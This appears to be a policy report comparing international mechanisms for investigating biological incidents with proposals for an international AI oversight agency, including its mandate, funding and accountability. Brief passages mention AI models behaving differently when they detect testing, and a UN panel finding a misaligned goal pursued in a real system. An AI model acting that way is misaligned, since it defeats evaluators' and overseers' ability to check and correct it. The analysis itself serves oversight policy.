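The Security Council has no formal role, so no permanent member can veto an investigation. Past Secretaries-General have consulted Council members beforehand, but they were not required to. In the 1980s, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar investigated Iraqi chemical attacks on Iran even though the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed it at first.

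An accused state can also use the mechanism to clear its name. In 1992, after Azerbaijan accused Armenia of using chemical weapons, Armenia requested an investigation, which found no evidence that it had. In Syria in 2013, investigators confirmed chemical weapons use in four of the seven cases they examined. Nobody has yet used the mechanism for a suspected biological attack.

The main practical weakness of the Secretary-General's Mechanism is that it has no standing inspectorate. Instead, UNODA keeps a roster of people and laboratories nominated by governments. In July 2026 the roster listed 649 qualified experts who could join a team, 139 consultants who could advise the Secretary-General, and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). Sixteen experts attended that month's basic training course in Johannesburg, the seventh since 2022. If all seven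 courses were that size, they would have reached about 112 people, or roughly one in six of the experts. The mechanism's deadlines are also optimistic. The team for Syria took five months to deploy, even though the Syrian government was among those that had asked for it.

The roster also leans towards the West. In November 2024, Western Europe and associated states supplied 250 of the 637 qualified experts and 47 of the 92 laboratories, while Latin America and the Caribbean had one laboratory. UNODA keeps the names confidential. A government that disliked a finding could easily complain about the roster, though other countries could partly address that complaint by nominating more people.

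The Secretary-General also cannot force a country to admit a team. Governments are expected to grant access quickly under the mechanism's guidelines, but they can refuse. In the early 1980s, before the mechanism took its present form, the governments accused of chemical attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan refused to cooperate, and the investigators reached no firm conclusion. In the example, a team could probably start work quickly if the affected government had asked for it, but might never get in if the hostile neighbour had made the request.

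The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so it could not have examined Russia's 2022 claim that laboratories in Ukraine were developing them.

Russia has tried to change how the mechanism works. In 2020 it proposed a General Assembly resolution under which states would deal with biological allegations only through the BWC, so any request for an investigation would go to the Security Council. The First Committee rejected it by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran supported the resolution as a whole but voted against the paragraph on the Council because it thought Western countries had too much influence there. Later Russian drafts, which asked only for a review of the guidelines, also failed.

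Russia also suggested that experts write a separate procedure for investigations under Article VI of the BWC. This would duplicate existing rules, leaving states with two sets for the same allegation, only one of which would be open to a veto. Russia argues that the Secretary-General's guidelines are decades old and need updating. That is a fair point about the science, but the Secretary-General can already revise them, and UNODA updated the technical appendices in 2007 to take more account of biology.

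### Toxins and the OPCW

Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans. Both the BWC and the CWC ban them as weapons. If tests showed that the farm workers had been poisoned with ricin, the OPCW could investigate with its own inspectors if the country belonged to the CWC. If the country did not belong, the Secretary-General would lead the investigation and the OPCW would help, as its agreement with the UN requires.

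This overlap works well in theory because the agreement specifies who leads. But a state attacked with a toxin can call on permanent inspectors, while one attacked with a virus has to rely on a roster of experts. A biological agency with its own inspectors would correct that imbalance, but it would need a similar agreement with the OPCW. Otherwise, two teams might test the same samples and publish different findings.

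Attribution is harder. No permanent team has the task of tracing a biological attack to its source, and a team sent by the Secretary-General may trace one to a laboratory or culprit only if its mandate for that mission allows it. For chemical attacks, the OPCW has an attribution team that works on Syria, and the organization can also offer expertise to other members investigating attacks on their own territory.

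Victims can get help without waiting for any of this. WHO can send medical support whatever the cause, and a member of the CWC can ask the OPCW directly for help against a toxin. Only the assistance promised under the BWC depends on the Security Council.

### The Joint Assessment Mechanism

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism (JAM) to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin without a new treaty. NTI first suggested it in 2020, after an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in which players had to respond to a fictional outbreak without knowing whether an accident or an attack had caused it.

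NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism* describes JAM as a small permanent unit in the UN Secretary-General's office, with a roster of outside experts. Between emergencies, it would combine disease reports from WHO with other public information, such as scientific papers, satellite images, social media and financial transactions. Such information can help prevent attacks, as it did when a large online order of castor beans helped German authorities stop a planned ricin attack in Cologne. But many governments would want to know who had authorized a UN office to study such data, and NTI has not yet settled how JAM would check its sources.

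In an emergency, WHO would normally investigate first. If the origin remained unclear, the Secretary-General could ask JAM to establish the facts, and NTI wants it to be able to start within 48 hours. What happened next would depend on what it found:

- If the outbreak looked natural, WHO would take the case back.
- If it looked deliberate, a state could make a formal allegation and so open the way to the Secretary-General's Mechanism.
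- If it looked like an accident, the Secretary-General would decide what to do.

This would fill much of the gap in the example, because somebody could examine the laboratory and the border without anyone having to accuse the neighbour first. But NTI accepts that the case would go no further than it does now if no state were willing to make an allegation. Accidents would still have no settled procedure. JAM would also need the affected country's consent to visit, and NTI lists the incentives for governments to cooperate as an open question.

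JAM would answer to the Secretary-General, who could create it without a vote, decide when it should act and receive its findings. NTI prefers this to a General Assembly resolution because it seems more feasible and leaves room to adapt. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would probably have to decide whether to create JAM, and any later Secretary-General could close it. A resolution would take longer and might fail, but it would give JAM a mandate from all member states, and an accused government would find it harder to dismiss JAM as one official's project.

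Russia complained to the Security Council under the BWC in 2022, as Shearer and colleagues record, so NTI's paper is wrong to say that no state has ever done so. The paper treats the supposed absence of complaints as a sign that governments doubt the existing procedures. The outcome of Russia's complaint supports that argument better than an absence of complaints would have.

JAM is still a proposal. Jakob and colleagues agree that it addresses a gap but think its political, financial and technical feasibility needs more discussion.

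### A non-governmental body for prevention

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) has been operating since 2024. NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience* describes it as an independent, Geneva-based organization that provides tools for safe research. It is best known for free software that companies can use to check synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Its director, Piers Millett, was once deputy head of the BWC's support unit, according to the World Economic Forum's *Piers Millett*.

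IBBIS would have no official role in the outbreak near the border. Its work comes earlier, when a laboratory orders DNA or decides how to store a pathogen. The need for this work is growing. According to a count cited by NTI, the number of maximum-containment laboratories worldwide rose from 13 in 2000 to 69 in 2023.

As a non-governmental organization, IBBIS answers to its own board and, less formally, to its donors, so it can improve its software without waiting for 189 governments to agree. But it cannot require a company to use the software or a government to open a laboratory to inspection. It complements a treaty agency but is a poor substitute for one, although governments could write its standards into national law.

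### Would security work damage trust in health agencies?

NTI wants JAM outside WHO because WHO relies on governments to report outbreaks early and let its staff in. A government that expected a weapons inquiry to follow might delay reporting by a few days, which can lead to many deaths in an epidemic. Governments are protective of their territory. In May 2021 an independent panel recommended that WHO should be able to investigate serious health threats without waiting for the host's permission, and Medical Xpress (2021) reported significant pushback from member states.

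The usual objection to keeping health agencies out of security work is that nobody would then settle where a suspicious outbreak came from. Rumours and accusations would spread, and Jakob and colleagues warn that even unfounded allegations can worsen a conflict. COVID-19 also weakens the argument for separation, because governments seem to resist questions about an outbreak's origin whichever body asks them. WHO approached China as a health agency, with no mandate to look for weapons, and still did not get the information it wanted.

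There is still a good case for having someone other than WHO judge whether an outbreak was deliberate, but complete separation is unrealistic. WHO helped the Secretary-General's team in Syria in 2013 and has a standing agreement with the UN on such missions. JAM would use WHO's data and, as NTI proposes, include a liaison officer employed by WHO. WHO could also ask the Secretary-General to activate JAM. Because of these ties, the government in the example might see little difference between telling WHO and telling JAM.

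The most useful step would probably be a rule, agreed before any outbreak, on which samples and data WHO may pass on and when it must tell the country concerned. NTI invites suggestions on how the bodies should share resources but has not proposed such a rule.

### Kazakhstan's answer on duplication

Part of the confusion over Kazakhstan's agency comes from language. WHO uses "biosafety" for preventing accidents and "biosecurity" for preventing theft and misuse. The Trench points out that Kazakh and Russian each have one word for both. The original proposal therefore sounded to many governments like a plan for a second health agency.

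At the 2022 conference in Geneva, participants told Kazakhstan that there was "no harm in overlap" but that it should strictly avoid duplication. They cited as an example its plan to help organize international vaccine projects, work that WHO and others already do. They also advised it to assess existing mechanisms before defining the proposed agency's mandate.

In its November 2024 paper, Kazakhstan wrote that the proposed agency should complement existing bodies. It called for a mapping of the relevant organizations, mechanisms and treaties to show how they relate to one another and where the gaps are, but did not specify who should do it. It also argued that a single agency would save money by bringing together the mechanisms now under discussion in the BWC.

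Kazakhstan responded to the question of overlap with WHO by saying that WHO itself works on security. It publishes guidance on laboratory biosecurity and can send out a biosafety and biosecurity inspection team. This shows that health and security work already overlap, but not that a second organization should work in the same area. A sceptic could use the same facts to argue for expanding WHO's team.

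Kazakhstan published its draft statute on the same day it called for the mapping, but the mapping should come first because it could change the agency's purpose. Judging by the outbreak near the border, an agency would add little to detection or vaccine work. It would add much more by employing investigators, as one proposal at the 2022 conference suggested. Kazakhstan's summary describes a permanent team of trained experts who would go to the site of an accident or attack at the request of the state concerned.

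Such a team could not replace the Secretary-General's Mechanism, because any UN member can use the Mechanism, including states outside the agency. As with chemical weapons, the agency could investigate in its member states, and the Secretary-General could investigate elsewhere with its help.

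## Who a proposed AI agency would answer to

The governments that want an international agency for AI have so far described it in one sentence, whereas Kazakhstan's draft statute for a biological agency has 24 articles. That sentence is the last of three demands in the call that Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched in New York on 21 September 2026. Researchers have worked out fuller designs, which differ mainly in what the agency would check and how much they require of the United States and China.

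### What the signatories asked for

In the text that Finland's president published, the signatories want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The signatories chose cautious verbs. An institution could "enable" verification by training national inspectors without ever entering a laboratory itself, and it could convene governments without having any authority over them. As Hindustan Times noted, the signatories did not specify the thresholds. They also did not say who would appoint the institution's head, instruct it, fund it, read its reports or be able to close it.

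Some news reports made the proposal sound firmer than it is. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, published by cash.ch, described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, relayed a summary in which the institution would summon states that cross the limits. In the original text, states meet when thresholds are crossed, and a company's model is much more likely to cross one than a government is. A government might therefore only be asked to explain what one of its companies had built, rather than to answer for crossing a limit itself.

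The call first demands that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. A company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, so this needs a law. The signatories did not specify who would choose the evaluators or receive their findings. The second demand, on governments and regional organizations, includes common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents.

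Twenty-two leaders had signed at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Some reports misreported this as 22 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. By 20 November the total was 32 states (about a sixth of the UN's members) and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

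The United States, China, France, Italy and Poland did not sign at the launch. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has since hosted a summit that issued its own call, which 17 states and ten AI developers endorsed.

### Inside the UN or outside it

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* summarized a Politico interview in which Stubb said he preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject it just because it came under the UN. DCNews took this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the UN.

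Stubb's preference is somewhat ambiguous because the IAEA is an independent treaty organization and not strictly part of the UN. An office in the UN Secretariat would be part of the UN, but it would have no members of its own to answer to.

Støre told Politico that he would welcome the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, taking up the subject. He considered both more focused than the UN. China belongs to the G20 but not to the G7, and neither group has a treaty or a permanent staff that could run inspections. But they can create bodies that do have staff, as a G7 summit did in 1989 with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

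This route would be faster, but many of the call's own supporters would lose their say. Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and Norway belong to neither group. An institution that the G20 founded could admit them later, but the founders would already have chosen its rules.

### Two earlier answers

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about AI that would far surpass human experts. They expected the world eventually to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for projects to build such AI. Above a certain level of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They wanted individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. They did not discuss who would appoint the authority or give it instructions.

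*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, considered an agency but did not recommend one yet. It preferred lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. It said member states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The Secretary-General had appointed the experts on the body, and one of its two chairs, James Manyika, was a Google executive. His position does not discredit the advice, but it is an early example of the difficulty of getting expertise on AI without going to AI companies.

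The 2026 incidents make the advisory body's condition easier to argue for. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that, on the day of the launch, Guterres urged states to explore an institution, so he evidently thought it was time to revisit the question.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would never need to license a company. It would work like this:

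1. The organization sets minimum standards for how states regulate civilian AI.
2. Each state licenses and supervises the developers in its territory.
3. The organization checks the state's regulation and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. Certified states refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also withhold inputs such as specialized chips.

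A developer would answer to its national regulator, and the regulator's government would answer to the organization. Trade would give the system its force, because a state that failed to regulate would lose customers, and other states would not need the Security Council's permission to stop buying from it. Excluding military AI makes the scheme easier to accept, but a project would escape oversight if a government moved it into its defence ministry.

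The design borrows from several existing bodies, including the FATF and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN specialized agency that audits national aviation regulators. These two differ greatly in whom they answer to. The table also includes the UN climate convention of 1992, the best-known example of another kind of arrangement that researchers have proposed for AI.

| | ICAO | FATF | UN climate convention |
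|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | A council of 36 elected states | The members, who choose a president | The UN Secretary-General, after consulting the parties |
| Who gives instructions | The assembly and the council, by vote | The members, by consensus | The conference of all parties, by consensus |
| Who pays | Member states | Members | The parties; donors |
| Who receives reports | Member states; ECOSOC | Members' ministers; the G20 | The conference of all parties |
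| Who can change or end the mandate | Member states, by amending its treaty | Its members, without a treaty | The parties, by amending the convention |

An AI organization modeled on ICAO would give nearly every country a vote. One modeled on the FATF could begin sooner, with about 40 members, but other countries would have to meet standards they had not helped write.

Neither pattern guarantees equal treatment of large states. In 2016 the FATF's evaluators rated the United States non-compliant with the rule on identifying the real owners of companies. The FATF lists countries with serious deficiencies, which makes banks wary of dealing with them, but it did not list the United States. An AI organization that found fault with American regulation would be even more tempted to go easy on the United States, because refusing American AI would hurt its members far more than it would hurt most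 sellers of ordinary goods.

### Agreeing on principles first

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has proposed a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. CIGI argues that neither national policy nor the market will spread the benefits of AI fairly. It also argues that because the risks cross borders, governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from misuse or loss of control without other governments' help.

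A framework convention is a short treaty that sets out aims, basic duties and a regular conference. States add more demanding obligations later, in separate protocols that each government can accept or refuse. One of these protocols could create an agency. This structure suits a technology that changes quickly, since states can replace a protocol without renegotiating the whole treaty.

However, the climate convention's parties have never agreed on a rule for voting on substantive decisions, so they work by consensus. A similar convention on AI would probably face the problems that consensus causes the Biological Weapons Convention. A government can also support the principles of a framework convention for years while avoiding every protocol that would burden it. The United States joined the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries'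 emissions.

### A ban led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the opposite approach, putting the most demanding obligations in the treaty itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid using more than 10^24 calculations to train any model, about a twentieth of the research group Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023). It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

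The inspectors would track chips, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a facility they could monitor. This makes the scheme much more like nuclear safeguards than the other designs are, because advanced chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories.

The agency in this design would answer to the coalition's members and, in practice, mostly to the two that led it. That is probably unavoidable, since no inspector could enforce such a ban on either of them against its will. Other states would get protection from a danger they could not control, but they would give up the chance to build large models. The draft allows members to use sanctions and, as a last resort, force against any state that keeps building them, even one outside the coalition.

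The researchers themselves wrote that the political will for this did not exist, and that better training methods could undermine the limits. A developer that needs fewer chips can hide more easily.

A related idea would allow the most dangerous research in only one place. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the "Island" model of Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, in which a joint international laboratory would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility. Wasil points out that someone would still have to check that nobody was doing the same work elsewhere. The laboratory and the inspectorate should not have the same head, because the laboratory would benefit whenever the inspectors closed a rival project.

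### China's cooperation organization

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government offered the city as its headquarters. Xi Jinping promoted the plan that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Chinese officials said its purposes were joint innovation, wider access to AI and better coordination of rules.

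The announcement did not include a charter, so it left all five accountability questions open. The location matters less than the charter. A host government controls visas and can lend staff, but an organization in Shanghai could still elect its own head and give each member one vote, much as the OPCW does in The Hague.

The organization's announced purposes would give it no reason to inspect a Chinese developer or anyone else. It could provide poorer countries with useful training and software, and a place to agree on standards. It does not compete directly with an inspectorate, but governments might come to see joining one as a substitute for joining the other.

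### What the companies control

Private companies have a stronger position in frontier AI than they did in nuclear power. They own the models, the training records and most of the computers, and they employ many of the people who know how to test the models. According to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalization, gave this as a reason for the call, saying that the research frontier lay with a few companies in a few countries.

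In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) argues that the UN has focused on how people use AI and has almost no presence where companies make it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. He expects companies to cooperate because they can cite a favourable evaluation as a credential.

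The prospect of a credential gives developers a reason to submit to testing, but not a reliable one. The credential is worth most to developers that expect to pass, and under a voluntary agreement, those that expect to fail can delay the test or limit what evaluators see. An agency would therefore need a legal right of access, which it would have to get from governments.

The OPCW inspects private chemical plants under the chemical weapons treaty, although no company has signed it. Each member state must pass laws that apply the treaty's ban to people and companies on its territory, and must set up a national authority to deal with the inspectors. If a company refuses to admit them, its government is in breach of the treaty. An AI agency could use the same arrangement for data centres and laboratories, and companies could reasonably ask for the trade secret protection that chemical manufacturers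 get.

Even with access, the agency would be short of expertise. A chemical inspector can take a sample to an independent laboratory. An AI model is harder to check independently, because it may behave differently once it detects a test and its developer usually knows it best. The agency would have to recruit from the companies it inspected, at much lower pay, and some recruits would hope to go back. Conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before inspectors may return would help, but excluding everyone with a link to a developer would leave few qualified people.

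### Who could order a developer to stop

None of the four designs would let an international body give orders directly to a company. The order would have to come from a government, like the US order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026. Two weeks later, Accascina reports, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release its most capable model to about a hundred American institutions. He attributes both decisions to the White House. No foreign government had a vote, although many depended on the result.

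The European Commission comes closest to an international authority over developers. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a company that refuses. But these powers cover only the European market, so the Commission could keep a dangerous model from European customers without stopping its developer from training or using it in California.

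The International Seabed Authority is one precedent for a global body that can halt a private company's work. It signs contracts with mining companies, each of which needs a member state to sponsor it. Under Article 162 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its council of 36 states may issue emergency orders to suspend operations that threaten serious harm to the marine environment. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement for training runs, making the sponsoring state responsible for enforcing an order to suspend one.

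A weakness of this precedent is that the United States never joined the convention. In April 2025, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, asked the US government for permission to mine the international seabed without the authority's approval.

### If the United States or China stays out

An AI agency would run into the same difficulty much sooner, because most frontier developers are in those two countries.

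| Design | Whom the body would check | Who could stop a developer | If the United States or China stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | National regulators | The national regulator | Members could restrict trade with it, at a high cost to themselves |
| Superintelligence agreement | Governments, data centres and chip supplies | The national government, which the treaty would oblige to act | The agreement could not work as designed |
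| Framework convention | Governments, as far as later protocols allow | The national government | Talks could go ahead, but a safety protocol would miss many developers |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Nobody, on its announced purposes | The national government | It could operate without the United States, but hardly without China |

In theory, certification deals best with countries that refuse to join, because it penalizes them. The penalty would work well against a small country that hoped to attract developers with weak rules. It might fail against the United States, since members would have to give up American models that their own companies use every day and could lose access to American chips in retaliation. China could also hold out for a long time, because it makes more of its own hardware and has a large home market.

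The US and Chinese governments may prefer to deal with each other directly. Senior officials from both countries pledged further talks on AI safety the day before the launch of the Finnish–Norwegian call, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump and Xi met that week, the US government announced a dialogue on the subject and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

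Such a channel could be more useful in an emergency than an agency that neither the United States nor China had joined. But it would answer only to those two governments, and either could end it by ceasing to reply. Stubb told Politico that guardrails would be in both countries' interest. If he is right, the call's signatories may help most by preparing an institution that the two could join later. They would have to resist offering either country a veto in return for joining.

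### How far the IAEA comparison holds

Afina and Lewis objected that AI has nothing like uranium for inspectors to measure. Advocates of chip monitoring can partly answer this, because large training runs need thousands of specialized processors and a great deal of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Monitoring chips helps less after training, because a finished model fits on ordinary storage and anyone who steals it can run it on far less hardware. By counting chips, an agency might learn who could build a dangerous model, but not what an existing one can do or who has a copy.

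Wasil also objects on political grounds. Governments created the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown them what nuclear weapons could do, whereas in November 2024 they still disagreed about whether and when AI would become a comparable threat. The incidents of 2026 have narrowed that disagreement but have not produced a similar consensus, and the signatories themselves chose the word "explore".

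Wasil also doubts that an agency could enforce much, because the powerful states it would rely on change their positions. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, badly weakening it. He still thinks verification is worth having, because technical findings from a trusted body give governments something to negotiate over. He points to the IAEA's emergency centre, which shares information during a nuclear accident and lets countries ask for help. An AI agency could do similar work without any power to punish, and this would fit the signatories' idea of convening states.

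A more awkward difference between the IAEA and an AI agency is which countries each most needs to inspect. The five states whose nuclear weapons the NPT recognizes admit IAEA inspectors only where they choose to, and the leading nuclear powers built the system mainly to check everyone else. In AI, the leading powers are the ones that most need checking, so an agency that copied the nuclear arrangement would focus on the wrong countries. The OPCW is a better precedent, because the United States and Russia had by far the largest declared stocks of chemical weapons and destroyed them under its inspectors' supervision. But both had already decided they could do without those weapons, and neither the United States nor China has decided that about frontier AI.

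Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, rejects the whole approach. He told cash.ch that governments have lost control of companies, not of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions.

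He is right about how long an agency takes to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and it was established in July 1957, while AI developers now release new models every few months. Existing law is also the only thing that could stop a developer this year. But prosecution mostly happens after harm has been done, and his plan would leave the decisions with the EU and the American government. A country such as Kenya, which signed the call, could do little if the American government chose not to prosecute.

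## How an AI agency would fit with existing bodies

Eight bodies and projects already do some of the work that governments might give an AI agency. Together they assess the science, host political talks, write standards, test models, track incidents and train officials. None of them can order a developer to do anything, although some of their member governments can.

| Function | Body | Who chooses its head or members | Who pays | Who receives its reports | Who can end it |
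|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The UN, within existing resources; donors | The Assembly; the Global Dialogue | The Assembly |
| Scientific assessment | International AI Safety Report | The British government chose the chair | Mainly Britain | The governments that support it; the public | Britain and the other supporters |
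| Political dialogue | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs | The UN, within existing resources; donors | Governments, through the co-chairs' summary | The Assembly |
| Technical standards | ITU | Its member states | Member states; companies that join | Its member states; ECOSOC | Its member states, by amending its treaty |
| Ethical standards; capacity building | UNESCO | Its member states | Member states; donors | Its member states; ECOSOC | Its member states, by amending its treaty |
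| Policy standards; incident monitoring | OECD | Its member states | Member states; donors | Its council of member states | Its member states |
| Model testing | Network of AI safety institutes | Each government, for its own institute | Each government | The member governments | The members, who can also leave one by one |
| Coordination; capacity building | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) | The Secretary-General | The UN budget; donors | The Secretary-General and the Assembly | The Assembly; the Secretary-General for internal organization |

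### Standards, testing and incidents

The ITU writes technical standards that let equipment and software from different makers work together. Companies can pay to join and help draft the standards, but only governments elect its head. Members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that includes the United States but not China, has had principles for AI since 2019. It also runs a public database of AI incidents, which draws largely on news reports.

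Government safety institutes test AI models, and since 2024 they have worked together in a network. GZERO Media lists its early members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has no treaty and no inspectors. Each institute answers to a government that may also want its country's companies to succeed.

An AI agency would probably do better to use these institutes than to build its own laboratories. The OPCW, for example, sends chemical samples to national laboratories that have passed its tests. An AI agency could ask two institutes from different countries to examine each model, so that no government was the only judge of its own company. But developers would resist sending a model abroad, because a copy could be stolen and used. Evaluators might therefore have to work on the developer's computers,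 where the developer could watch them.

The duplication is clearest in scientific assessment. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023, and it provides the secretariat. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the panel also covers jobs, languages and the benefits of AI. Having both is cheap, and a government that distrusts Britain may accept a similar finding from the UN. But the two are not fully independent, because Bengio helps to lead both.

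### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to non-military AI. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.

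More than 2,600 people applied. AP (2026) reports that the ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed the applicants and that the United States complained that the selection was "non-transparent". In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of those selected by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained because of one Russian member, which suggests that governments could vote only on the list as a whole.

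The United States has a broader objection. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN to keep to its core missions, such as peace and human rights. That is a strong reaction, given how little power the panel has. Under the resolution, the panel is to analyse existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can't tell governments what to do. It also has no right to test a model or see a company's records.

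The panel can work quickly, though. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment, and a brief on the Hugging Face incident in September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes that brief. The panel found that three conditions researchers had long warned about had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. This is awkward for the panel because it is not allowed to discuss military AI.

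The July report also bears on whether the world needs an agency. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel describing the institutions that could independently assess capabilities and risks as "embryonic". Safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* adds that even most advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. So the panel can document the lack of independent testing but cannot do the testing itself.

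The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and New York will host the next. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology envoy share responsibility for its secretariat. The heads of the ITU and UNESCO answer to their organizations' members, and the envoy answers to the Secretary-General. UN News (2025) described the sharing of significant AI incidents as one of the dialogue's purposes, though the resolution never mentions incidents. A yearly meeting would also be of little use in an emergency.

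At the July meeting, a session co-chair told delegates that the world has enough AI principles but "needs a common way to prove they're being implemented," according to the United Nations transcript. No one in the dialogue has the authority to ask for such proof.

The Assembly can reconsider both mandates during its session that begins in September 2027. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, so a majority could change the panel's mandate or close the panel before those terms end. No state has a veto, and the resolution sets no expiry date.

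A majority may be harder to assemble now. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had proposed the text. Its deputy ambassador said that AI should not be the monopoly of a few states or companies, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. EU members had voted for the panel in February, so the result may reflect distrust of Russia more than new doubts about the UN.

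### What the Bridgetown summit asked for

The framework that Guterres requested at the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, falls somewhere between a discussion and an agency. He wanted it to be "principles-based" and "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. allAfrica reports that it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone.

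A risk-management framework is usually a guide to finding, measuring and reducing risks. The best-known one for AI, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, is voluntary. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who heads ODET, similarly described the Bridgetown proposal as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, according to Global Issues.

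Such a framework could prepare for an agency. Inspectors need to know what they are checking, and governments cannot easily compare results if they describe the same danger in different words. WAM reported that Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terminology. Trager and colleagues propose an organization that would certify national regulators, and it would need this kind of common standard to certify them against.

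But the framework could also become a substitute for an agency. Guterres wanted compatible national approaches rather than a single model, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. A government that didn't want foreign inspectors could adopt the framework, change it to suit its own companies, and say it had dealt with the problem.

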